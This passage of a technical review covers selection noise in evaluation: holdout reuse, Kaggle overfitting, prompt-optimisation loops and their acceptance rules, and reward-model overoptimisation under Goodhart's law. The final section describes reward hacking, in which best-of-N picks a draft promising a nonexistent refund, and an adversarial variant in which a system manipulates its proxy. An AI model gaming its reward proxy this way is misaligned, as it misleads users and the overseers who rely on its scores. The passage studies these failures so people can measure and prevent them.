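Two well-known defences limit how much participants can learn from the scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard that shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best, so an attacker who submits random predictions learns almost nothing. This guarantees that the leaderboard scores stay close to the true ones, whatever strategy the participant uses. In the paper's simulated attack, an ordinary leaderboard soon became inaccurate,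 while the Ladder's bias stayed small.

The guarantee requires a lot of data. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) estimates that an error of ε requires about M/ε³ test items, ignoring constants and logarithms, where M is the number of accounts a participant holds. With one account and an error of one percentage point, that is a million items. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can have an error below the order of √(log k/n), so the same error would require at least about 1/ε², or ten thousand, items, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

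The other defence is the reusable holdout. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, present an algorithm for it called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout data:

1. The analyst asks for a quantity, such as a model's accuracy.
2. The algorithm calculates it on both the training data and the holdout data.
3. If the two values differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm adds some noise, it returns the training value.
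4. Otherwise it returns the holdout value with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The analyst therefore learns something new about the holdout only when she has overfitted the training data. The noise provides differential privacy, which means changing any single holdout item would barely change the probabilities of the answers. She can't detect single items, so she can't fit her models to them.

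She can ask very many questions as long as few of them use up the budget. But *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of overfitted hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size. The method's accuracy guarantee is also loose. The explicit error bound in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) is never below the threshold divided by √β, where β is the allowed chance of failure. For a threshold of 2 points and 95% confidence, that is about 9 points, which is too coarse to compare similar configurations.

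### Why competitions show so little overfitting

Participants in Kaggle's machine-learning competitions can submit many times and see their scores on a public part of the test set. Scores on a private part determine the final ranking. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cites these competitions as clear evidence that reusing held-out data leads to overfitting, and refers to reports on Kaggle's blog and user forums.

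Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, looked for this kind of overfitting in 120 competitions and found little. For the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, they plotted every submission's public score against its private score. The fitted line lay close to the diagonal in all but one competition. Among the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the gaps between the two scores were typically below one percentage point.

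Three competitions had large gaps, and each had an unusual test set. In one, the public and private parts came from different distributions. Another had a public set of only 90 items, and the third had about 4,000 items from just seven people.

Some overfitting may still have occurred. Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often chance alone would produce each gap, and found more improbable gaps than expected, especially among the top submissions. They caution that many submissions resemble each other and that a huge test set makes even a tiny gap improbable.

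Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the effect directly in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, training 36,000 models on five image and language tasks. In each run they drew 30 random configurations, chose one by its validation score and one by its test score, and compared the test scores of the two. Choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a much smaller collection of sentence pairs.

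On 2,000 newly collected images, the two choices did about equally well, so the extra accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only inflation. The eight model types ranked the same under both rules in three tasks. In the other two tasks, one pair of adjacent model types with nearly equal scores swapped places.

Several things can explain why the theory predicts so much more overfitting than these studies found:

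- **Intent.** The bounds cover an attacker who designs submissions to extract the answers. Most participants try to build a good model, and a random search doesn't respond to its scores at all.
- **Similar models.** Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, attribute part of the difference to models that make largely the same predictions. Errors that all candidates share can't affect which one wins. In Fregonara and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, the validation and test data picked the same configuration almost half the time.
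- **Many classes.** Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, show that attacks are harder when each question has many possible answers. Learning that a yes-or-no answer is wrong reveals the right one, but with 1,000 classes it leaves 999 possibilities.
- **Size.** The public test sets of the four largest accuracy competitions had at least 3,171 items, compared with 100 in the smallest runs that Schneider and colleagues analysed.

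Differences in dataset size probably explain most of the apparent conflict between the Kaggle results and the 10% of severe cases. The studies also measured different things. Roelofs and colleagues measured meta-overfitting, the gap between public and private scores, which can average near zero even if some searches end on a worse model than they had earlier. Prompt searches often reuse a few dozen items or fewer, so the small-data results are the better guide to them.

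The experiment by Fregonara and colleagues covers one short random search at a time. It can't show what happens after thousands of guided trials, or after many research groups have used the same test set for years.

### Which remedies help

Cross-validation has the most consistent evidence of benefit. Across the 14,400 runs, Schneider and colleagues estimate that five-fold cross-validation, which trains each configuration five times instead of once, reduced test regret by 0.006 compared with a single split, or 0.6 percentage points where the metric was accuracy. They estimate that repeating it five times, which takes 25 trainings per configuration, increased the reduction only to 0.007.

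Reshuffling takes less compute. The engineer draws a new split into training and validation data for each configuration, but still trains each one only once. This gives up the advantage of testing all candidates on the same questions, which depends on errors that all candidates share. In tuning, though, similar configurations tend to share errors that very different ones don't. An unlucky shared split can therefore make all the configurations near the best one look bad, while a whole group of poor ones looks good.

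When each configuration is scored on a new split, chance affects each score separately, so at least one of the good configurations is likely to score well. Nagler and colleagues show that this helps when many configurations are nearly as good as the best and their errors are only weakly related. When the errors are strongly related, reshuffling only adds noise to the comparison. Reshuffling makes almost no difference to cross-validation, which uses every row for validation regardless of the split.

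In their experiments, a reshuffled single split gave about the same final ROC AUC as ordinary 5-fold cross-validation, with a fifth as many training runs. Schneider and colleagues found that with a single split and ROC AUC, reshuffling lowered the odds of overtuning by 23% and test regret by 0.006. It also raised meta-overfitting by 0.055, so the selected model was better but its validation score was much more inflated. Across all metrics and validation methods, reshuffling had close to zero effect on regret. With log loss and little data, it usually did harm.

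Makarova and colleagues proposed an early-stopping rule for Bayesian optimisation. It ends the search when the largest plausible improvement is smaller than the standard error of the cross-validation score of the best configuration so far, because gains that small can't be trusted. When Schneider and colleagues added the rule to HEBO, the odds of overtuning fell by 42%. The rule's main benefit, however, is the computing time it saves. The final test score got worse almost as often as it got better, because some searches stopped before they found a good configuration.

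Bayesian optimisation can also choose its winner by predicted average score instead of the best single score. Its surrogate model calculates this prediction, called the posterior mean, from a configuration's own score and those of similar configurations. This pulls an isolated lucky score towards those of its neighbours, much as shrinkage pulls it towards the prior mean. In a study of 118 datasets, Julien-Charles Lévesque found that choosing by the posterior mean gave better models than choosing by the best single score. This evidence covers only support vector machines, and the Bayesian searches that Schneider and colleagues reanalysed did not use this rule.

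Lévesque also tried choosing the winner on a separate selection set, which made the final models worse because it left less data for the search. Holding out data to estimate the winner's final score also leaves less for the search. Nested cross-validation reduces this problem by repeating the whole search several times, each time leaving out a different part of the data and scoring only the winner on it.

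The repeated search has to include every choice that depended on the scores. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2025) points out that users often try several ways of filling in missing values or selecting variables and keep the one that scores best, without realising that this is tuning too. If the engineer makes such choices by hand on the full dataset before the nested procedure starts, the procedure's final score will still be too optimistic.

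## How much of the progress reported by language-model-driven search is selection noise?

Suppose an engineer asks a language model to improve the instruction it follows when sorting customer messages. In each round, the model writes four new versions, she scores them on the same 16 messages with known answers, and she keeps the best one if it beats the current version. After 20 rounds, the logged accuracy has risen by 12.5 percentage points, or two more correct answers out of 16. She can't tell from the log whether the instruction has improved or merely suits those 16 messages.

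Hu and Tang measured the difference by also scoring instructions on 600 held-out items. Most of their runs used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and the same model answered the questions and rewrote the instruction. The tasks were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; TREC, which sorts questions under 50 possible labels; and Banking77, which matches a bank customer's message to one of 77 purposes. Each run started from a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question," and used the same selection set throughout.

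The first study was exploratory and had two weaknesses. The four failures shown to the model in each round came from the selection set, so a larger set provided more varied examples as well as more accurate scores, and most configurations had only three runs. Hu and Tang then fixed five hypotheses and a new design in writing before starting a second study. They took the failures from a separate pool of 256 items, used 600 new held-out items and ran each main configuration eight times for 20 rounds.

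### Most rewrites made the instruction worse

In some runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on the held-out items, including those that the loop rejected. On TREC, at least 75% of first-round rewrites beat the one-sentence start. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the model and task, and on average these later rewrites lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using a 14-billion-parameter model to write the rewrites changed these later figures little.

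With 16 selection items, the real lead of a round's best-scoring rewrite over the round's average was only 1% to 51% of its measured lead. The winner's-curse formula predicted this shortfall well. For changes accepted in the first round with 16 items, it also predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points, close to the measured 9.1. Its errors in single settings could still be large. On Banking77, for example, it predicted 7.0 points, but the measured value was 12.9.

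The table shows what had accumulated by the end of the pre-registered runs under greedy acceptance, which keeps any rewrite that scores higher than the current version. All figures are in percentage points.

| Model and task | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 16 items | The same, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
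| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The larger set reduced the excess in the final score by 10.5 to 15.9 points, and the reduction was statistically significant everywhere except on Banking77 (p = 0.058). Banking77 is the engineer's case from the start of this section, in which selection scores rose by 12.5 points while real accuracy barely changed.

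The TREC gains were real and large. The 7-billion-parameter model started at about 37% accuracy, and a hand-written instruction defining all 50 labels raised it by 17 points, slightly less than the loop did with 256 items. Real gains on TREC grew with the size of the selection set for both models. Real gains on GSM8K did not, and no acceptance rule gained more than 3.1 points, so there was little real improvement to find even with more accurate scores.

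Every run had 20 rounds, so a run with 256 items used 16 times as many evaluations as one with 16. The comparison therefore shows the value of more testing, but not whether a fixed evaluation budget is better used on more items or on more rewrites. A small exploratory experiment with a fixed budget per round found no clear advantage for either.

### Starting from a good instruction

Progress is easy when the search starts from a one-sentence instruction. When Hu and Tang repeated the loop with Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model, accuracy on TREC rose by 37 to 39 points at every selection-set size. Almost all of that gain came in the first round. Most engineers would already have a better instruction than "Classify the question.", so the later rounds are closer to ordinary practice.

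Hu and Tang therefore restarted the loop from an instruction that one of its earlier runs had produced. With 16 items, the reported gains were still above 10 points on both tasks, but the real gains were close to zero or negative. With 256 items, the reported gain on TREC was 6.0 points and the real gain was 4.6. These figures are averages over eight runs per configuration. Hu and Tang added the last four runs after seeing the results of the first four, and they treat the combined significance tests as exploratory.

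They also tested two published prompt optimisers. GEPA keeps a pool of programs, rewrites their instructions in response to failures on small batches of training items, and returns the program that scores best on a validation set, which serves as its selection set. MIPROv2 proposes a list of instructions, then searches among them using Bayesian optimisation. For both optimisers, Qwen3.5-4B did the task and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the instructions, and they ran each configuration five times.

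| Search | Task | Reported gain, 16 items | Real gain, 16 items | Reported gain, 256 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loop, good start | TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Simple loop, good start | Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, one-sentence start | TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, one-sentence start | Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, one-sentence start | GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
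| GEPA, good start | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, good start | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2 | TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2 | Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 validation items, about half of GEPA's reported gain on TREC was real when it started from one sentence. When it started from a good program, at most a sixth of the reported gain was real on either task. GEPA's published gains come from separate test sets, so these figures don't cast doubt on them. The problem arises when a user treats the validation score as the result.

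GEPA's real gains did not depend on the size of the validation set. The one-sentence runs in the table had a budget of 1,000 evaluations, each of one program on one item. Testing a program fully on 256 validation items uses about a quarter of that budget, so the runs with 256 items found only three programs. When Hu and Tang extended the budget to 2,250 evaluations, GEPA found 91 programs with 16 items and nine with 256. The real gains on TREC were almost equal, at 18.5 and 19.0 points. The extra programs may have made up for the noisier scores, or the first few rewrites may have captured most of the possible gain in both cases.

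MIPROv2 did benefit from the larger set on TREC, where its real gain was higher in each of the five pairs of runs and doubled over all five together. It had the same candidate instructions with either set, so a small set saved evaluations but did not let it try more of them. Ties also made it harder to choose a candidate. In three of the ten runs with 16 items, six to nine candidates shared the best score, and MIPROv2 kept the first, which was the starting program.

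### Can a lucky incumbent block better candidates?

When a loop reuses its selection set, the incumbent's score stays inflated by the luck that helped it win. A better rewrite may then fail to replace it, just as a better robot controller rarely beats a stored lucky score. Rescoring the incumbent would not remove the inflation, because the items are the same. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in.

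An incumbent's lucky score is no barrier to a rewrite that shares the same luck. Rewrites of one instruction tend to get many of the same questions right, so a version that keeps the phrases behind the incumbent's lucky answers may keep those answers too. The more luck the rewrite inherits, the smaller the barrier, but the amount inherited can't be determined from the incumbent's score.

Several results fit the idea that an incumbent's luck raises the bar for later changes, so that their gains are overstated by less. In rounds 11 to 20 of the pre-registered runs, the incumbent's score on 16 items was 13.6 points too high, after allowing for the starting instruction's own luck. When a change was accepted against an incumbent that had itself won on those items, its measured gain was 5.2 points too high on average. The model for fresh items would have predicted 9.7 points.

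None of this proves that lock-in makes the loop miss real improvements. In later rounds, 14% of rewrites appeared better than the incumbent by less than 1.8 points, and the loop accepted almost none of them. But 1.8 points is about the standard error of the held-out measurement, so many of these rewrites may have had no real advantage.

The most direct test was to draw a new selection set in every round, so that the incumbent could not keep a score inflated by chance. Hu and Tang tried this in one exploratory setting with 64 items, comparing three runs that used new sets with three that used a fixed set. With new sets, the loop accepted 33 changes instead of 16, but its real gain fell from 21.3 to 14.4 points. If most proposals are harmful, an inflated score that blocks nearly all changes can do more good than harm. Three runs of each kind are too few to be conclusive, and the runs with new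 sets also had fewer valid rewrites per round.

### The case for stricter acceptance

Shawn (2026), in *PACE*, argues that the acceptance rule is the weak point of these loops. A change with no real effect that alters a fifth of the answers will beat the incumbent on 40 items about 43% of the time. A loop that tests many such changes will therefore accept many of them. PACE replaces the simple comparison with a betting game:

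1. Start with a wealth of 1 and test the incumbent and the new version on the same items.
2. Ignore every item that both get right or both get wrong.
3. On each remaining item, bet half the current wealth on the new version. If it was right, multiply the wealth by 1.5. If the incumbent was right, multiply it by 0.5.
4. Accept the new version as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If the items run out first, reject it.

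If the new version is no better, the bets are at best fair, and the average wealth can't grow. The probability that wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, however often the engineer checks it. She can stop as soon as it reaches 20, which saves evaluations. Eight wins in a row are enough, because 1.5⁸ is about 25.6.

Shawn tested PACE on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, using 40 items for selection and 120 separate items for an audit. In one experiment, the starting instruction contained a planted harmful sentence, and removing it produced a very large gain. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% brought no improvement in the audit. PACE accepted only the removal of the harmful sentence. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules ended with the same gain of 57 points. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points and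 greedy acceptance 54, but the greedy results varied too much for five runs to establish the difference.

In another experiment, the models' answers varied randomly and no large improvement was available. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no improvement. The weakest model lost 4.9 points under greedy acceptance. PACE accepted almost no changes and stayed near the starting accuracy.

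Both experiments favour a strict rule, because a gain of 57 points is obvious on 40 items, and rejecting everything is best when no gain is available. The harder cases have moderate gains hidden among many harmful proposals. In a version with a milder planted fault, Shawn saw a hint that a strict rule can miss some of the available gain, as PACE gained 14 points and greedy acceptance gained 18.

Hu and Tang's pre-registered runs included such cases, and no stricter rule improved the overall result. They did not include PACE itself in that study, but they tested three other rules with 16 items:

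- McNemar's test, a standard test for paired right-or-wrong answers, needs at least five wins and no losses to accept a change at the 5% level. On TREC it ended 7.4 points below greedy acceptance with the smaller model and 12.3 below with the larger. It accepted only three changes in 16 runs.
- Select-then-confirm picks the best rewrite on half of the items and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. It ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance on average, a difference that could be chance.
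- A calibrated rule used pilot runs to estimate how much of a measured gain was likely to be real. It ended 2.1 points lower, with a 95% interval from −4.3 to +0.1, so the data leave almost no room for an average benefit.

The same rules looked better when Hu and Tang tested them on isolated decisions with 16 fresh items. On average, greedy acceptance lowered accuracy by 0.47 points per decision, while the calibrated rule raised it by 0.28. PACE as published raised it by only 0.02 points, because it rarely has enough items to accept anything. With 128 items, greedy acceptance raised accuracy by 0.50 points and PACE raised it by 0.43.

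Reuse probably explains much of the difference between single decisions and whole runs. The greedy rule accepted a change in 44% of the isolated decisions with 16 items, and 58% of those changes were harmful. In the pre-registered runs with 16 items, it accepted a change in only about 11% of rounds, and 28% of those changes were harmful. Because the greedy rule was already accepting few changes in these runs, perhaps due to lock-in, a stricter test had fewer harmful changes to block and still risked rejecting good ones.

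Reuse also weakens the guarantee behind the tests. The 5% limit applies to one candidate tested on items not used to produce or choose it. Picking the best of four rewrites before the test, or reusing items from earlier choices, breaks that condition. Shawn likewise limits the claim to single decisions and leaves the effect of reuse over a whole run to be tested experimentally.

A strict rule still makes sense where the engineer expects few real improvements, or where every change requires extra work, such as a new safety review. On Banking77, no change passed McNemar's test with 16 items in eight runs, and the outcome was slightly better than the greedy loop's. For tasks like TREC, the evidence favours accepting changes freely and measuring the result separately.

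### Checking the result on unused items

To measure the gain separately, Hu and Tang propose scoring only the starting instruction and the current one on 64 items that the loop has never used for selection. This takes only 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that a loop with 16 selection items uses to score its candidates. They tested the idea on 151 runs with 16 selection items, comparing each estimate of the gain with the gain on 300 other held-out items.

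| How the gain is estimated | Average error | Typical error of one estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The loop's own scores | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| The loop's scores after shrinkage | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 16 unused items | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 64 unused items | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Audit with 128 unused items | −0.1 | 4.4 |

The typical error is the root-mean-square error in percentage points. Shrinkage needs no extra evaluations and removes most of the average bias. However, it corrected too much on TREC and too little on the other two tasks, because chance shifted the scores of all the candidates in a round together.

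The audit with 64 items is right on average, but its typical error of 5.7 points is about as large as the average real gain of 6.2. An engineer can use it to expose a reported gain of 25 points that is really 2, but she would need a few hundred items to tell whether a new instruction is 3 points better or 3 points worse. For loops that selected on 256 items, the audit's typical error was 6.7 points, compared with 4.7 for the loop's own score. The larger selection set had reduced the bias in the loop's score so far that the sampling error of 64 new questions mattered more. As with any held-out set, she must also leave the audit items out of every decision, including a choice between finished loops.

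*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Hu and Tang, 2026) addresses the related problem of reporting a result after a search has reused benchmark items. Its method, SIREN, measures how much this reuse inflates the result and uses held-out splits to estimate how well the whole procedure of tuning and then deploying will perform. SIREN corrects the result a search reports and, unlike PACE, does not change what the search accepts. Its statistical guarantees depend on assumptions about how the search shortlists candidates and makes its final choice.

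### Apparent gains without any training

Measurement noise can also look like progress when nothing has changed. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied self-training, in which a language model generates answers and then trains on a filtered selection of them. As a control, they ran the same evaluations on an untrained copy of the model, Qwen3-8B.

On 200 mathematics problems, the untrained copy appeared to learn six problems and forget nine between two evaluations. The model always chose its most probable next word, a setting many people expect to give identical answers. Most of the changes came from batching, where a server processes several requests together and tiny numerical differences can alter an answer. With 64 requests at once, 16 of the 200 verdicts changed between two passes. With one request at a time, four still changed.

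A popular measure of new abilities had a more serious flaw. It counts the problems that a model never solved in, say, 128 attempts before training but solved at least once afterwards. By this measure, the untrained copy gained 7 of 25 competition problems. Some of the 25 were included only because the first 128 attempts had been unlucky, so a few successes were likely the second time. This is the winner's curse in reverse, since scores selected for being low tend to be higher when measured again, which looks like improvement.

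Requiring two successes instead of one removed all seven false gains. But Xu and colleagues had 11 separate evaluations of the untrained model, and across the 110 ordered pairs of them, the stricter measure still found false gains in 5.8% of the unsolved problems. Because a single control run is itself a noisy measurement, they replaced the measure with a statistical test of each problem against all 11 evaluations together, which found no false gains in any untrained copy they held back to check it.

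Some changes remained after this correction. Training on answers from a stronger model improved results on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the original model rarely or never solved, compared with 0 to 2 for three forms of self-training. Two self-training methods also did damage that noise can't explain. On a separate set of 1,163 problems of intermediate difficulty, they made the model lose 88 to 106 problems, compared with 8 for the untrained control.

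### Searches over agents and programs

A search can also look successful because the comparison gave it more computing power than the alternative. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), Hu and Tang examine searches over an agent's harness, the code and instructions that surround its language model. They report that evolved harnesses did not consistently beat test-time scaling at the same computing budget. Test-time scaling spends the extra computation directly on answering the questions, for example by making several attempts at each. Even an unbiased score would not reveal this problem, because the harness may really have improved while a simpler use of the same computation would have done as well.

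Searches over programs avoid selection noise when the evaluator can check the result exactly, as when AlphaEvolve looks for a network with as many links as possible. Selection noise returns when the programs have to learn from data.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve, a language-model-driven search system, to design probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, in this case to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. AlphaEvolve started from an existing design, the attention probe, and tried about 2,500 others. Training the same design from different random starting values gives different error rates, so a design can score well because of a lucky start. Kramár and colleagues attribute a large early improvement in the search score to "climbing randomness", and test results improved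 less than the search scores did.

The search nevertheless found something useful. Test error, weighted by how serious each kind of mistake is, fell from 3.5% for the attention probe to 2.5% for the final design. The attention probe missed 88% of attacks hidden in very long inputs, while the final design missed 5%, a difference far too large to be luck. But false alarms on long harmless inputs rose from none to 1.7%. On public datasets with another model, the final design did no better than the attention probe, so its advantage may be limited to problems like those it was selected on.

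Selection noise is also only one possible reason why test gains lagged behind. The test data included kinds of attack that were absent from the search data, and the search weighted errors differently from the final test. Both differences would have remained even if the scores had been noise-free. To reduce the noise, Kramár and colleagues trained each design from several random starts and combined the results. They also simulated a simplified search, with assumed distributions for real improvements and measurement noise, to judge whether more accurate scores would be worth the extra computation.

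## When does harder optimisation of a proxy make the true result worse?

Suppose a company's language model drafts replies to customers, and a second model scores each draft. The company draws N drafts and sends the one with the highest score. The drafts come in three kinds:

| Draft | Share of drafts | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but vague | 80% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct and clear | 19% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
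| Promises a refund that doesn't exist | 1% | 1.0 | 0 |

The scoring model scores 99 out of 100 drafts correctly. Its average score is 0.56 and the true average is 0.55, so an ordinary check would show little wrong. The error is proxy bias, so scoring the drafts again or testing on more customers would not reduce it.

| Drafts drawn (N) | Average proxy score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
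|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.29 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

More draws help at first because a single draft is usually vague. With ten draws, the chance that all of them are vague is 11%. After that, another draw rarely finds a better draft, but it still has a 1% chance of producing a draft with a false promise, which outscores every other kind. The average true result is highest at ten draws. From 37 draws onwards, the company would do better to send its first draft unscored.

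Beyond ten draws, the proxy score rises while the true objective falls, which is called overoptimisation. It is a case of Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain that strong optimisation moves a language model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where its scores are least reliable. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about best-of-N, where a scoring model can be accurate on typical drafts but inaccurate on the ones that typically score highest.

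David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four variants, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, apply to language models:

- The regressional variant is regression to the mean, caused by random error in the score.
- In the extremal variant, proxy and true objective agree in the ordinary range and separate at the extremes. Longer answers may be better up to a page, while the scoring model prefers ten pages.
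- In the causal variant, the proxy relies on a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
- In the adversarial variant, the system under optimisation actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see this in their experiments, because their models were too weak.

### What the tails decide

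Whether stronger selection helps depends on how often very large errors occur compared with very large true values. Suppose each candidate's proxy score is the sum of its true value and an independent error, both normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation one. By the shrinkage formula, the expected true value is half the proxy score. Stronger selection still helps in this case, because raising the selected score from 4 to 6 raises the expected true value from 2 to 3.

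Now suppose the error follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. It looks much like a normal distribution in the middle but has heavier tails, so extreme values are far more common.

| Proxy score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 |

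With normal errors, the most likely way to reach a score of 10 is a true value of 5 and an error of 5, because two moderately rare events are more likely than one extremely rare event. With heavy-tailed errors, a single very large error is the more likely explanation, and the candidate's true value is then close to average. In this case, the expected true value peaks at a score between 3 and 4, then falls towards zero, the expected value of a candidate picked at random.

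Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the effect of selecting ever higher proxy scores depends on the tails of the error and true-value distributions. Their results cover a general class of distributions and assume that error and true value are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has sufficiently lighter tails, selection eventually gives no expected gain. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential curve and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit. If the error's tail is exactly exponential and the true value is normally distributed, the expected gain levels off above zero.

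Selecting on a proxy can push the winners' average true value below its starting level only if the proxy's errors depend on the true values. If the errors are independent, a candidate with a higher true value always has at least as good a chance of reaching a high score as one with a lower true value, so selection never favours worse candidates, however heavy the errors' tails are.

### When the gain turns negative

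Whether more draws help depends on the average true value of the outputs at each proxy score. If this average keeps rising with the score, more draws always improve the result on average. If it rises and then falls, as in the customer-service example, raising N far enough makes the result worse on average. The result ends up worse than with no search if the outputs with the very highest scores are on average worse than a random output.

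When the true values and errors are normally distributed, a higher proxy score implies a lower expected true value exactly when the correlation between them is below −s/e, where s is the standard deviation of the true values and e is that of the errors. If s is 1 and e is 2, the correlation has to be below −0.5. At −0.75, a proxy score of 4 implies an expected true value of −1, and harder optimisation lowers the expected true value from the first step. When the errors vary less than the true values, no correlation is strong enough to cause this.

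Harder optimisation can also make results worse when the proxy scores of correct and incorrect answers are unequally spread. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring incorrect ones. It finds four patterns as N grows, including steady improvement and reward hacking. It also shows that reward hacking can occur with normally distributed scores if the scores of incorrect answers vary enough.

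Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. Correct answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while incorrect ones have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Choosing the higher-scoring of two answers raises accuracy from 50% to 59%. But only 14% of answers with a score of 4 are correct. The highest-scoring of 100 answers almost always scores above 3 and is correct less than about a quarter of the time.

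An error that averages zero at every true value is no protection either. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Outputs with true values between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have none. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with lucky errors, so selection can't raise the expected true value without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it is 1, because the best of the mediocre outputs need the least luck.)

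They also tested whether reward models have heavy tails. A reward model scores answers to predict which one a person would prefer. When they scored 16,000 answers from a chat model, the scores looked roughly normally distributed. That sample is too small to reveal a fault that occurs once in a million answers, so they also searched directly for high-scoring text. The highest-scoring text they found was only about 2 points above the average answer and was extremely improbable under the chat model.

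Light-tailed scores are evidence of light-tailed errors, but not proof. If the errors are light-tailed, the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues observed must have another cause. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely one is dependence, meaning that the features that make a reward model overrate an answer also make the answer worse.

### Measuring optimisation pressure

Researchers usually measure how hard a search has optimised by how far its output distribution has moved from the starting one. If output i had probability pᵢ at the start and has probability qᵢ now, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is:

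KL = Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

The KL divergence of the search's output distribution from the original one is zero when nothing has changed and grows as the search concentrates on outputs that used to be rare. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

For best-of-N, the divergence can be calculated without knowing anything about the outputs. Rank every possible output by the share of the starting distribution that scores below it. A random output's rank r is spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the winner's rank has density N · rᴺ⁻¹. Putting these two into the definition gives:

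KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula gives about 0.6 nats for four draws, 3.6 for a hundred and 10 for 60,000, so each further nat takes almost three times as many draws. It is exact when different outputs never tie on score and every individual output has a negligible probability. Otherwise it is an upper limit. In the customer-service example, best-of-10 has a true divergence of 1.14 nats, compared with 1.40 from the formula. However large N gets, the true divergence can't exceed log 100, or 4.6 nats, because the most the search can do is always send the draft that began with a probability of 1%.

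Limiting a search's KL divergence from the starting distribution also limits how much it can change the average true value. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that if true values start out normally distributed with standard deviation s, no method within a budget of K nats can raise their average by more than s√(2K). By the same argument, no method can lower the average by more than that, so a budget of 2 nats lets it move by at most two standard deviations in either direction.

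*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a similar limit. If the proxy's errors lie within a range of width M, the average gap between proxy and true reward can change by at most M√(K/2). By best-of-20, this limit exceeds M, so it no longer guarantees anything.

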